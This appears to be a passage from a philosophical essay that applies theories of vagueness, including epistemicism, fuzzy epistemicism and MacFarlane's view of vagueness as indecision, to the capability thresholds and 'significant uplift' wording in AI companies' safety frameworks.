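None of these philosophers applies epistemicism to AI evaluations, but the view bears on where to put a tripwire. Suppose a company promises to strengthen its safeguards once a model is dangerous, and knows only that the boundary lies at some score from 41 to 80. If it puts its tripwire at 60 and the boundary is at 50, it will break its promise with every model that scores from 50 to 59, and it will never find out. A tripwire at 40 would come before every possible boundary. It would also work on Watson's view, because all the scattered dangerous cases lie above 40.

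The hidden boundary does not mark a jump in harm. The version at 57 could do almost as much damage as the version at 58, even if only one of them counts as dangerous. The boundary matters because whether the company keeps its promise depends on whether the words of that promise apply to a given version.

If the boundary is really at 70, a low tripwire will make the company impose strong safeguards on models from 40 to 69, which are not dangerous. A company that cared only about avoiding this could use the same reasoning to wait until 80, when it could be sure that the model was dangerous. Epistemicism therefore supports a tripwire below the range only if leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards is worse than imposing them on a safe one. This is a reasonable assumption when the harm could be thousands of deaths, but it comes from ethics, not from the theory of vagueness.

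The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 had a similar rule. A model could keep the lower of two sets of safeguards only if the company showed that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The company expected that it might be in this position for a long time, with models that it could not show were close to a threshold but whose risk it could not rule out.

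Anthropic included the margin to allow for later improvements, since customers might fine-tune a model, or thieves might steal it and make it more capable in the months after testing. The policy did not mention vagueness as a reason, but the rule favored caution in cases of doubt, as an epistemicist who feared dangerous models more than needless safeguards would recommend.

But "sufficiently far away" is vague too. If a model at 30 is sufficiently far from the threshold, a model at 31 seems to be as well, and the sorites paradox arises again lower on the scale. An epistemicist would say this phrase also has a hidden boundary. To be certain of staying below it, the company would need a second margin below the first, and if it described that margin in words, it would probably need a third.

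A measurable trigger ends this regress. The 2025 policy contained some numbers, but most of them determined when Anthropic had to test again, not how far from a threshold a model had to be. For example, the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Its rule for automated AI research was closer to a tripwire. If a model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours, Anthropic would consider the research thresholds ruled out. "A wide range" is vague, but the company could replace it with a list of tasks and a pass mark.

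### The short history of "significant uplift"

Epistemicism is weakest in explaining how use could create exact boundaries. As Jackman puts the problem, it is mysterious how our use of "bald" could make a man with 342 hairs bald if they average 5.0001 millimetres in length, but not if they average 5.0002. An epistemicist can at least point to centuries of use of "bald" by millions of people. But only a small number of companies and reviewers have applied phrases such as "significant uplift" in company safety policies, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023.

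Jackman's example of a new word shows why this is a problem. If someone casually invents "bink" for a shade of pink common on houses in Bermuda, epistemicism seems to imply that they have immediately and unknowingly given the word an exact boundary.

An epistemicist could reply that "significant uplift", unlike "bink", is not a new word. Williamson holds that vagueness in complex expressions comes from their parts and how they combine. Hardly anyone has discussed who counts as "tall for a lighthouse keeper", but the phrase has clear and borderline cases because "tall" already has a meaning. Likewise, "significant" and "help" have long histories of use.

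This reply works better for "tall" than for "significant". A significant pay rise and a significant rise in the risk of a pandemic are very different amounts, so the way people talk about pay is little guide to how much help to a weapon-maker should count as significant. That must also depend on the purpose of the policy. On Matthew Mosdell's variant of epistemicism, sharp boundaries come from good practical reasoning. If so, uplift might become significant at the point where someone reasoning well would strengthen the safeguards, even if people had rarely used the phrase before. But where danger rises smoothly, it is hard to believe that good reasoning favours stronger safeguards at 58 and not at 57. Mosdell's variant may therefore explain roughly where the boundary is without explaining why it is exact.

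The short history also affects where the tripwire should sit. If a dozen companies' frameworks largely fix the meaning of "significant uplift", one company could move the boundary noticeably by rewriting its framework, whereas one speaker can hardly change the meaning of "tall". The boundary could then lie anywhere in a wider range, so a tripwire meant to sit below the whole range would have to be lower.

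Jackman argues instead that later use helps to fix what words mean now. In 1650, people did not distinguish gold from platinum. Chemists could tell them apart by the time large amounts of platinum turned up in the eighteenth century, so we now say that someone who called a platinum ring "gold" in 1650 was wrong. Jackman thinks that if the platinum had turned up before they could, "gold" might have come to cover both metals, and the same remark would have been true. A court might even introduce a term intending later judges to settle its hard cases. On this view, decisions that companies and regulators have not yet made could fix the exact boundary of "significant uplift".

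A phrase might fall out of use before anyone settles its boundary, and companies revise their frameworks often. Jackman answers that speakers commit themselves to eventually making their words precise, even if they never manage it. That may save the logic, but it creates a problem for accountability. A company could release a borderline model and decide a year later that help of that kind was not "significant", and that decision would help make the release consistent with its policy from the start. The risk would be smaller if courts or outside evaluators made some of the later decisions, because the company could not decide alone what its promise had meant.

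## Fuzzy epistemicism: degrees of truth with hidden boundaries

Epistemicists accept that danger comes in degrees but hold that the sentence "this model is dangerous" is always either true or false. Degree theorists think the sentence itself can be partly true. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith argues that some sentences are truer than false ones but less true than fully true ones. On this view, the example scale's value of 0.5 for a model at 60 means that "this model is dangerous" is true to degree 0.5.

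MacFarlane's 2010 chapter "Fuzzy Epistemicism" combines the view that truth comes in degrees with the view that the meaning of a vague word fixes exact boundaries that nobody can know. His argument for combining them concerns what happens when people half-believe something, and it depends on how degrees behave when sentences combine.

### Calculating with degrees of truth

A common set of rules comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews states them in its review of *Cuts and Clouds*, the book that contains MacFarlane's chapter. The table applies them to a model that scores 60 (dangerous to degree 0.5) and a model that scores 70 (dangerous to degree 0.75).

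| Form | Rule | Example | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 minus the degree of A | The model at 70 is not dangerous | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| A and B | The lower of the two degrees | The models at 60 and 70 are both dangerous | 0.5 |
| A or B | The higher of the two degrees | The model at 60 or the model at 70 is dangerous | 0.75 |
| if A, then B | 1 if B is at least as true as A; otherwise, 1 minus the difference | If the model at 70 is dangerous, then the model at 60 is dangerous | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

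The reverse conditional, "if the model at 60 is dangerous, then the model at 70 is dangerous", is completely true, because its second part is truer than its first. When every sentence has a degree of 0 or 1, the rules give the same results as standard logic. The degree of a combined sentence also depends only on the degrees of its parts, which causes a problem discussed later.

### Forty small losses

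The sorites series had 41 versions of a model, scoring from 40 to 80. "The version at 40 is not dangerous" is completely true. "The version at 41 is not dangerous" is true to degree 0.975, and each further point takes off another 0.025. Each of the 40 conditionals, such as "if the version at 57 is not dangerous, then the version at 58 is not dangerous", is true to degree 0.975, because its second part is 0.025 less true than its first.

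These small losses add up with each use of *modus ponens*. If A is true to degree a, and "if A, then B" is true to degree c, then under Łukasiewicz's rules B is true to at least degree a + c − 1. Each step of the argument therefore lowers this minimum by 0.025.

| Steps taken | Conclusion reached | Guaranteed degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The version at 40 is not dangerous | 1 |
| 1 | The version at 41 is not dangerous | 0.975 |
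| 10 | The version at 50 is not dangerous | 0.75 |
| 20 | The version at 60 is not dangerous | 0.5 |
| 40 | The version at 80 is not dangerous | 0 |

Epistemicists say that exactly one of the 40 conditionals is false, whereas degree theorists say that all of them are slightly less than true. People accept each conditional because it is so close to the truth, and they do not notice how much the small shortfalls add up over 40 of them.

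Uncertainty can build up in a similar way. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, describes an author who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. She is reasonable, because many small doubts add up to a large one. In probability theory, ten premises that are each 90% likely can validly lead to a conclusion with zero probability.

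The line-drawing argument needs a different answer. It concludes that somewhere in the series, a version that is not dangerous is right next to one that is. Degree theorists usually treat such a claim as exactly as true as its truest instance. One of the truest instances is in the middle of the series, where "the version at 59 is not dangerous" is true to degree 0.525 and "the version at 60 is dangerous" is true to degree 0.5. The instance as a whole takes the lower degree, 0.5, so the argument leads from completely true premises to a half-true conclusion.

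Degree theorists who follow these rules therefore have to give up some of standard logic. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, thinks we should want this. A person with $50 million is rich and a person with $1 is not, but few people want to conclude that a single dollar separates the rich from everyone else. In standard logic, deriving a contradiction from a sentence shows that the sentence is false, but on the degree theory it shows only that the sentence is not completely true.

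Keefe doubts that degrees explain the paradox as well as they seem to. The sorites argument also has a short form, with the general premise that if any version in the series is not dangerous, then neither is the next. On a common rule, this premise is as true as its least true instance, which makes it true to degree 0.975. One completely true premise and one nearly true premise then lead to a completely false conclusion, so even short arguments from nearly true premises are unreliable. A degree theorist could reply that the argument only looks short, because it uses the general premise 40 times. But then people would have to count how often they rely on a vague premise, which hardly anyone does.

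### Two ways to half-believe something

MacFarlane's main reason for accepting degrees comes from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who observed that half-believing a borderline claim is different from being unsure of a fact. Someone guessing how a penny landed is uncertain, but someone who can see exactly how much hair Harry has may still feel pulled towards both "Harry is bald" and "Harry isn't bald". Schiffer calls this ambivalence "vagueness-related partial belief".

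MacFarlane shows the difference with two coins. If both are fair, we should believe to degree 0.5 that coin A will land heads and to degree 0.5 that coin B will land tails. The tosses are independent, so we should believe to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose coin A is a borderline case of "shiny" and coin B a borderline case of "old". After inspecting them, we half-believe that A is shiny and half-believe that B is old. Multiplying would again give 0.25 for "A is shiny and B is old", but it does not seem irrational to half-believe that as well. Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" gives 0.5 here.

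The contrast is greater for longer descriptions. MacFarlane repeats Schiffer's example of Sam, who is a borderline case of "tall", "bald", "smart" and "funny". If our doubts were uncertainty about four independent hidden lines, and Sam had a 50% chance of being over each, the chance that he was over all four would be about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). We should then be fairly confident that he is not all four. But we seem to be about as ambivalent about the whole description as about each part of it.

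The same contrast would arise for any capability threshold with several vague conditions, though Schiffer and MacFarlane do not discuss AI. Suppose a threshold requires a model to give "meaningful" help to people with "basic" training in causing "severe" harm, and a model is a borderline case of all three. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about the model and still write very different reports. One who treats the doubts as uncertainty about independent hidden lines would multiply three 50% chances, put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 12.5%, and might report that it probably has not. One who treats them as ambivalence would report that the model half meets the threshold.

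The 12.5% figure holds only if the three lines are independent. An epistemicist could answer that they are not, because someone who suspects that the standard for "meaningful" is strict may suspect the same of "severe". If the lines always moved together, the chance of crossing all three would be 50%. This reply explains some cases of ambivalence, but it is less plausible for unrelated words like "bald" and "funny".

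Schiffer himself rejects degrees of truth. He argues that if "Harry is bald" were only half true, calling it true would be definitely wrong, but in a borderline case this does not seem definitely wrong. MacFarlane replies that "it is true that Harry is bald" should have the same degree of truth as "Harry is bald". If both are half true, calling the sentence true is just as correct as calling it false, which would explain why people feel pulled both ways.

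### Hidden starting and stopping points

Many philosophers saw no reason to give up the simpler division into true and false, because degrees of truth do not remove hidden boundaries. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, MacFarlane disputes this conclusion in his 2010 chapter. If every sentence is either true or false, then half-believing "Harry is bald" can only mean being unsure which it is, and Schiffer's coins suggest that this description is wrong. Degrees of truth describe half-belief better, whether or not they remove any boundaries.

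Suppose the meaning of "significantly help" makes the sentence "this model significantly helps novices" completely false up to a score of 43 and completely true from 77, with its degree of truth rising evenly in between. On MacFarlane's hybrid theory, such boundaries exist, but nobody can know where they are. A reviewer could be ambivalent about a model at 60 because the sentence is about half true of it. The same reviewer could be uncertain about a model at 44 because they cannot tell whether the sentence is completely false or very slightly true.

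The theory therefore still has sharp boundaries. Epistemicism has one hidden boundary, between false and true, while fuzzy epistemicism has at least two, where the degree of truth leaves 0 and where it reaches 1. There is also an exact score at which the sentence becomes truer than its negation. So the theory doesn't show that the word "dangerous" has no exact boundaries. It shows at most that very little changes at each one. Between scores of 43 and 44, for example, the degree rises only from 0 to about 0.03.

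MacFarlane later gave up hidden boundaries and came to hold that where to draw a line is a matter for decision. *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane, 2020) adds that degrees would make it even harder for speakers to coordinate, because two models can be sorted into dangerous and not dangerous in only four ways but can be assigned degrees in infinitely many ways.

### One number for uncertainty and vagueness

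Reviewers usually face uncertainty and vagueness together. They may not know a model's exact score, and the scores it might have may be borderline. Schiffer distinguished partial belief due to uncertainty from partial belief due to vagueness. He proposed that a person's degrees of both kinds of belief in a claim and in its negation, four numbers in all, should add up to 1. MacFarlane applied Schiffer's rules to a man who might be bald and a woman who might be tall, and found a case in which the four numbers added up to 0.97. He still found the distinction compelling but thought it needed better rules.

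Smith has a simpler proposal, which is that a person's degree of belief in a sentence should equal the sentence's expected degree of truth. The person lists the ways things might be, multiplies the probability of each by how true the sentence would be in that case, and adds up the results:

degree of belief = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

Here each p is a probability and each d is a degree of truth. Suppose that after a noisy evaluation, a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's true score is 50, a 50% chance that it is 60 and a 30% chance that it is 80. The degrees of danger at those scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Smith's rule gives a degree of belief of 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.6.

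Other evidence can lead to the same number:

| What the reviewer knows | Calculation | Degree of belief that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The score is exactly 64 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The score is 40 or 80, and 80 has a 60% chance | (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) | 0.6 |
| The score is 50, 60 or 80, with the chances given above | (0.2 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) | 0.6 |

The rule follows the laws of probability when there is no vagueness, and the rules for degrees of truth when there is no uncertainty. Smith argues that people need a single number because they can only act in one way at a time. For example, someone who hears a dog bark may wonder whether it is dangerous, and this doubt may involve both uncertainty and vagueness, but they still cannot both back away slowly and run.

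Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, argues that the rule does not describe what people believe. She imagines that Bob and Cam both know the height of Tek, a borderline tall man, but Bob is a little more willing to call him tall. Bob therefore seems to believe "Tek is tall" more strongly than Cam does. Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief because, when the height is known, it uses the actual degree of truth. It would likewise give 0.5 to every reviewer who knew that a model had scored 60, however strict or lenient they were.

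The problem seems worse on fuzzy epistemicism, because people would have to match their beliefs to a degree that nobody can know. But the theory also suggests a reply, which is to treat the hidden degree as one more uncertain fact. A lenient reviewer might think it equally likely that the model at 60 is dangerous to degree 0.3 or 0.5, and end up with a belief of 0.4. A strict one might think 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely, and end up with 0.6. This changes Smith's formula to use people's own judgements of how true the sentence is, as Keefe's criticism requires. The reply works only if people treat the exact degree as a fact they could be wrong about.

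Keefe also objects that a single number hides information that people need in order to act. Smith says it is irrational to bet on a borderline claim, because nobody could settle the bet. A degree of belief of 0.6 can therefore justify a bet when it comes from uncertainty but not when it comes from vagueness. Smith also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the claim is, but Keefe answers that nobody could settle that one either. This matters for AI because a better test could take the belief of the second reviewer in the table to 0 or 1, but it would leave the first reviewer's at 0.6.

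People also don't always act on a borderline case in proportion to how close it is to a clear one. Someone choosing a basketball player may prefer the taller of two borderline tall men. Someone who wants coffee may have no interest in a drink halfway between coffee and tea, or in one slightly closer to coffee. Keefe concludes that no single account covers our attitudes to borderline cases. People sometimes partly believe a borderline claim, sometimes are unsure, and sometimes refuse to answer. If she is right, Schiffer's observation describes one common reaction, which is a weaker basis for a theory of truth than MacFarlane needed.

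### Borderline cases of "borderline"

MacFarlane's chapter also deals with three traditional objections to degrees of truth. One is that "borderline" seems to be vague too. A long row of colour patches can run from clearly red to clearly orange even though nobody can tell any patch from the next. The clearly red patches seem to have no exact end, so some patches must be borderline cases of "clearly red". The same reasoning applies to "clearly clearly red", and so on without end. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A theory that assigns exact degrees seems to leave no room for it, because every patch either is red to degree 1 or is not.

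A fuzzy epistemicist can give the same reply as epistemicists, that the exact point exists but nobody can find it. This will not persuade anyone who rejects hidden boundaries, but a fuzzy epistemicist can accept that, because the case for degrees depends on Schiffer's observation and does not assume that hidden boundaries are impossible.

Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, that Smith deals with exact boundaries in another way, by allowing a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations of a language. On one interpretation, the degree of "dangerous" might start to rise at 38, and on another at 43. Each interpretation has exact boundaries, but no fact, even a hidden one, makes any of them the correct one. A critic can still ask where the cloud ends, since some interpretations are clearly unacceptable. Smith argues that "acceptable interpretation" is not itself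 vague, although it may also have more than one acceptable interpretation. Williams is less sure that this settles the matter, because linguists state their theories of meaning in ordinary vague words.

In the same volume as MacFarlane's chapter, Diana Raffman argues that higher-order vagueness is less theoretically important than most philosophers assume, and Crispin Wright argues that it is an illusion based on a mistake about ordinary vagueness. If either is right, the objection would be less of a problem for degree theories, but their exact boundaries would be no easier to find.

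### Uplift to whom, and for which task?

Words like "crowd" depend on several things at once, so it is hard to rank borderline cases, let alone give each one an exact degree. Even "tall" can have this problem. As MacFarlane notes, whether the Chrysler Building was the tallest in the world in 1929 depended on whether its spire counted.

"Significant uplift" is more complicated, because it depends on whom a model helps, with which task, and compared with what. Suppose it is true to degree 0.8 that model A significantly helps novices, but only to degree 0.2 that it significantly helps experts. For model B, the degrees are 0.3 for novices and 0.6 for experts. If novices and experts count equally, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.45. If experts count twice as much, A's average falls to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.5. The models' ranking changes with the weights, even though the facts about the models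 stay the same.

A fuzzy epistemicist could say that the meaning of "significant uplift" fixes the correct weights and that these are hidden too. This is harder to believe than a single hidden line, because people's use of the phrase would have to determine exactly how much helping novices counts relative to helping experts, and very few people have compared the two. Following Smith, a degree theorist could instead allow several acceptable sets of weights. The claim that A provides significant uplift would then be true to degree 0.4 on one set and 0.5 on another, and there would be no fact about which of the two models provides more.

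Developers can avoid part of the problem by naming a baseline and the people who receive the help, as OpenAI does for novices. But a model's usefulness may still differ between tasks. It may be very good at planning an experiment and much less useful when the experiment fails. Reviewers could assign a separate degree to each task instead of weighting the tasks, but they would still have to combine the degrees to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

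### Half-true contradictions

Under Łukasiewicz's rules, "the model at 60 is dangerous" and "the model at 60 is not dangerous" are each true to degree 0.5. A sentence that joins two others with "and" takes the lower of their degrees, so "the model at 60 is both dangerous and not dangerous" is half true. Williams finds it implausible that anyone should half-believe an explicit contradiction.

MacFarlane adapts a related example from Keefe about two men of borderline height. Its degrees of truth match those for a model at 56, which is dangerous to degree 0.4, and a model at 60, which is dangerous to degree 0.5. "Both models are dangerous" is true to degree 0.4. But "the model at 56 is dangerous and the model at 60 is not" is also true to degree 0.4, even though the model at 60 is more capable and no reviewer would take the second claim as seriously as the first.

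The rule for "or" has the opposite fault, because it can make a sentence less true than it should be. Keefe's example is a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. Most people would readily agree that it is red or orange, but the rule makes this claim only as true as the truer of its two parts, and both parts have middling degrees of truth. A harm on the border between Google's "significant" and "severe" tiers could produce a similar case. If it belongs to each tier to degree 0.5, the claim that it belongs to one or the other is only half true, even if every reviewer accepts it.

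One defence is that people sometimes say a borderline case "neither is nor isn't", which is also half true under the rules. This makes half-true contradictions seem less strange, but it does not help with the models at 56 and 60.

Smith defends the contradictions by redefining a valid argument as one whose conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are all more than half true. A contradiction can never be more than half true, and "dangerous or not dangerous" can never be less than half true, so Smith can keep the standard rules for both. Williams objects that logic is also supposed to guide belief. Under standard logic, people should be certain that the model at 60 is either dangerous or not and reject the contradiction completely, but under Smith's own rule for belief they should half-believe both.

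Smith's approach also changes the answer to the sorites paradox. He treats "if A, then B" as meaning "not A, or B", which makes the conditionals in the middle of the series much less true. The step from 59 to 60, for example, is true only to degree 0.5. The argument fails because some of its premises are no more than half true. But as Keefe points out, Smith can no longer explain why people accept every step by saying that every step is nearly true.

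A more radical solution lets the degree of a combined sentence depend on how its parts are related. Williams recommends considering every acceptable way of making a word precise and setting a sentence's degree of truth to the share of those ways on which it is true. On the example scale, there are 40 possible cut-offs for "dangerous", from 41 to 80. The model at 60 is dangerous on 20 of them, so the claim that it is dangerous still gets 0.5. No cut-off makes it both dangerous and not dangerous, so the contradiction gets 0. No cut-off makes the model at 56 dangerous and the model at 60 not dangerous, so that claim gets 0 too. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has developed a similar system, in which degrees combine as probabilities do.

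These systems remove the half-true contradictions, but they lose the result that led MacFarlane to degrees. If the cut-offs for "shiny" and "old" vary independently, coin A is shiny and coin B is old on only a quarter of the possible combinations, so the degree is 0.25, as it was for the coin tosses. No rule that uses only the degrees of the parts can avoid both problems. "Shiny" and "old" each have a degree of 0.5, and so do "dangerous" and "not dangerous", but Schiffer's example requires the first pair to combine to 0.5 and common sense requires the second to combine to 0. A degree theorist has to accept half-true contradictions, explain Schiffer's example in another way, or find a rule that treats the two pairs differently.

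### A dispute among AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers have had a similar debate about whether degrees of truth are needed. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Ngo argues against the idea that ideal reasoning consists of assigning probabilities to claims that are either true or false. Computer code can express only precise ideas, but ordinary language uses concepts without clear, fixed boundaries, so Ngo concludes that claims in ordinary language need values between true and false. He also thinks people should reason with whole models of the world instead of separate claims.

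John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that context and ordinary uncertainty explain the same cases. On this account, a vague sentence can express different precise claims in different settings, and a listener may be unsure which one the speaker means. He agreed that people should think in terms of large models, but denied that fuzzy truth-values would help them express much more of what those models contain. Ngo later said it had been a mistake to begin with fuzzy truth-values, and that most formal accounts of them seemed "pretty useless". He still thought it was hard to avoid giving models something like degrees of truth.

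Neither Wentworth nor Schiffer was discussing capability thresholds, but Wentworth's account offers a simple way to describe how someone reads one. A person who reads "significant help" in a company's framework may be unsure whether the company means a 10% or a 50% rise in novices' success. Each of these claims is either true or false of a given model, so the reader needs only probabilities. This works well if the company had a particular figure in mind and could be asked about it. If the company never chose a figure, the reader has no intended meaning to be unsure about. Schiffer's examples are also harder to explain this way, because people seem to remain ambivalent about whether a borderline shiny coin is shiny even when nobody else has said anything about it.

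## The line as a decision

If a company writes "significant help" without choosing a figure, there is no intended figure for readers to work out. MacFarlane came to think that most vague language works this way. People who call something "large" or "dangerous" usually haven't settled where the word begins to apply, and no hidden fact settles it for them. On this view, vagueness is indecision about where to draw a line, and people remove it by choosing where it goes.

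### Sorting apples

MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016) describes a new worker at an apple-sorting plant, where large apples go to the supermarket and the rest become juice. The conveyor belt has a millimetre grid, so the worker can see exactly how big each apple is. A supervisor points at apples and says "That's a large one" or "This is a small one". The worker learns from this how big an apple has to be to count as large in this plant, but nothing new about the apples' sizes.

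On MacFarlane's account, when the supervisor calls an 84 mm apple large, the supervisor proposes a plan for everyone to count apples of 84 mm and above as large. A worker who agrees adopts the plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who holds that "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack rather than a belief about a fact. The supervisor's plan doesn't yet cover an 83 mm apple, so the supervisor could later call it large or medium without contradiction.

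Many statements combine a plan with a factual claim. Suppose a safety committee calls a new model dangerous before the final test result arrives. It knows that the model's score is between 55 and 65, and it has agreed to set its line somewhere between 50 and 60. Its statement rules out only combinations in which the score falls below the line, such as a score of 56 with a line at 58. Every score and every line in those ranges is still possible. If the test then gives 56, the committee has to set its line at 56 or lower. If it instead sets the line at 60 before the result arrives, it is committed to the claim that the model scored at least 60.

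This changes how a reviewer should report a doubt that is partly about the facts and partly about what the word means. Under Smith's rule, a reviewer who thought a model had a 20% chance of scoring 50, a 50% chance of scoring 60 and a 30% chance of scoring 80 had a single degree of belief of 0.6 that the model was dangerous. In his 2020 lectures, MacFarlane argues that such doubts have no single number while the line is undecided. The chance that this model counts as dangerous is 80% if the line is from 51 to 60, and 30% if it is from 61 to 80. A reviewer who expects the committee to choose a low line still cannot average the two percentages, because a prediction about where the committee will put the line is not evidence about where the line already is.

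### Why a hidden curve is no easier to share

MacFarlane's 2019 argument against hidden boundaries starts from the premise that speakers want their listeners to recognise what they mean. An epistemicist can accept this, since anyone can understand "taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing the building's height. Perhaps people understand "tall" in the same way, without knowing the minimum height that counts as tall.

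MacFarlane replies that the Empire State Building has one height, whereas the line for "tall" or "large" moves with the speaker's purposes. He imagines eleven apples on a table, ranging from 52 to 92 mm. Someone can ask for "the large apple" and get the biggest, but could equally well have asked for "the four large ones". Speakers rarely have an exact line in mind, so listeners cannot recognise which one they intend. An epistemicist might say that everyone means "the line that applies in this conversation", but MacFarlane thinks this is too uninformative to help. A speaker who says "That's a nice one" without pointing at anything has failed to communicate, even though listeners know the speaker meant whatever "that" referred to.

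The argument also counts against fuzzy epistemicism, the view he had set out in 2010. To share a hidden curve, reviewers must agree on the degree of truth at every score, not just on one number as they would for a hidden line. Two reviewers might both think that "dangerous" is half true of a model that scores 60. If one thinks the degree of truth rises steadily from 0 at a score of 40 to 1 at 80, and the other thinks it does so between 55 and 65, they will assign degrees of 0.425 and 0.2 to a model that scores 57, and neither could ever find out whose curve was right.

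MacFarlane finds support in how people talk. When everyone knows an apple's size, "We could count it as large" sounds natural, while "It might be large" suggests that nobody has measured it. If someone instead compares the apple with a baseball of uncertain size, "It might be as large as that baseball" sounds fine, and "We could count it as being as large as that baseball" sounds odd. This is modest evidence, because people sometimes say "I'm not sure whether he's bald" about a man in plain view.

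MacFarlane still accepts one kind of unknown boundary. If the supervisor holds up an apple and calls it small, every smaller apple now counts as small, even if nobody has measured that one. This boundary is harmless because a ruler would reveal it. A company would create the same kind of boundary if it promised strong safeguards for any model at least as capable as a named older one, and it could locate the boundary by testing the older model.

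His argument is strongest for conversation. A published safety framework is more like a statute, and its readers may expect courts or regulators to settle its meaning later, so they need not guess what its drafters had in mind. But the practical conclusion holds either way. An epistemicist can agree that a company is free to stipulate a line at 60 for its own policy, while maintaining that "dangerous" already had a boundary somewhere else.

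### When a sharp line makes sense

MacFarlane gives a practical explanation for why a line between 83 and 84 mm seems wrong even if nothing in the meaning of "large" forbids it. People who draw a sharp line give up the freedom to adjust later, which they usually have good reason to keep.

He explains the pull of the sorites in the same way. Someone who has agreed to buy at least 15 balloons for a children's party will find it hard to object to 16, and then to 17, but has to refuse at some point. Philosophers usually present the sorites without saying what the classification is for, so there never seems to be a reason to stop. A company deciding when to strengthen its safeguards has a purpose, which can give it a reason to stop.

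MacFarlane lists conditions under which a sharp line would be reasonable. He thinks the apple plant might meet them all. The table applies them to capability thresholds, which he does not discuss.

| Condition | Does a capability threshold meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every case needs a consistent verdict | Yes, because a company must either apply the stronger safeguards to a model or not |
| The most useful criteria are clear from the start | Only partly, because researchers are still developing the tests |
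| The people doing the sorting can apply the criteria | Yes for a test score, but less so for "significant help" |
| Experience is unlikely to reveal a more natural place for the line | Uncertain, because danger might turn out to jump at some level of skill |
| Neither category has a limited number of places | Mostly, although strong safeguards cost money |

His contrasting case is a college admissions office that wants to admit between 90 and 100 students. If it fixed a minimum test score before reading the files, it might admit far too many or split a cluster of nearly identical applicants. The office does better to start with the clear cases and draw the line later. Capability thresholds fall between the college and the apple plant, which suggests choosing a precise line now and expecting to revise it as the tests improve.

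MacFarlane also explains why people use vague words when they could use precise ones. A vague word serves as a placeholder that lets a group start planning, since people can often agree on what should follow from a classification before they agree on where it begins. They might decide that children may not view pornographic images, and define "pornographic" afterwards.

AI companies have used "meaningful" and "significant" in much the same way, tying safeguards to these words before they could measure the relevant abilities well. That was reasonable when no model was close to the thresholds. It is harder to defend now that Anthropic has judged that one of its models has crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

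### Treating a model as dangerous

Williams, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, a response to MacFarlane under the same title, suggests that doubt about a borderline case is practical uncertainty about how to treat it. Williams's example is a meringue recipe that tells the cook to whip egg whites until they just form stiff peaks and then add sugar. A cook who is unsure whether the whites are ready should ask whether adding the sugar now will make good meringues, rather than whether the peaks are really just stiff. On this view, a reviewer who hesitates over a model at 60 would be wondering whether to give it the same treatment as clearly dangerous models.

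This lets people judge a line by how well the treatment it sets serves their purpose. It also limits what they can decide. The owner of a paint shop may put a reddish-orange paint on the red shelf or the orange one, but not with the greens. Similarly, a company can choose how to treat a model at 60, but it cannot make a model at 85 harmless by setting its line at 90.

Williams thinks local convention can settle cases where little is at stake. If one apple-sorting plant counts apples as "large" from 84 mm and another from 87 mm, neither is making a mistake. Conventions have less authority when the stakes are high. Suppose a criminal splits into two people, and Scotland and Wales adopt different customs about which of them to punish. Even if each custom is clear, people can still ask whether it is right to imprison the person it selects.

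A company's capability threshold is one of the high-stakes cases, since people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. Even if every employee consistently applies a line at 75, that does not show that 75 is a good place for it.

In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson describes a similar worry about theories on which speakers can settle moral borderline cases just by using words differently. Critics answer that a real solution has to appeal to reasons. MacFarlane's view faces the same criticism if "decision" means only a choice of words, but it can meet it if the people who draw the line have to defend the consequences of drawing it there.

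### A line that other people can use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls thresholds an essential element of safety frameworks and says that every framework sets them in advance. Employees need thresholds to know when to apply stronger safeguards, companies need them to judge whether their competitors are showing similar restraint, and governments need them to check whether a company has kept its promise.

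These groups can coordinate only if they reach the same verdict on the same model. Even if the meaning of "dangerous" puts its boundary at a score of 58, nobody knows that score, so an engineer cannot configure a safeguard to start there and a regulator cannot enforce it. A hidden curve would not help them either. Somebody has to choose a line that people can find, and the best defence of that choice is that it has better effects than the alternatives.

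### Like cases and reasonable times

Asgeirsson summarises an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott that shows what happens when officials leave a line vague. The state must prosecute a set of defendants "within a reasonable time", and their cases are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the one before. One more day doesn't seem enough to make a reasonable delay unreasonable. But unless the courts try everybody or nobody, they will at some point try one defendant and dismiss the charges against another who waited a day longer.

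Endicott concludes that vague laws treat like cases differently, give officials discretion and make decisions hard to predict. Asgeirsson criticizes the example for assuming tolerance, a principle most theorists of vagueness reject. Endicott could make nearly the same point by saying only that some of the delays are borderline cases.

A precise rule would be more predictable. If the law gave prosecutors exactly 180 days (an invented figure), everyone would know when time had run out. But a simple theft may need far less preparation than a complicated fraud, and the rule would give both the same deadline. Endicott argues that precision can make the law arbitrary in its own way, by ignoring "the reasons on which a law ought to be based".

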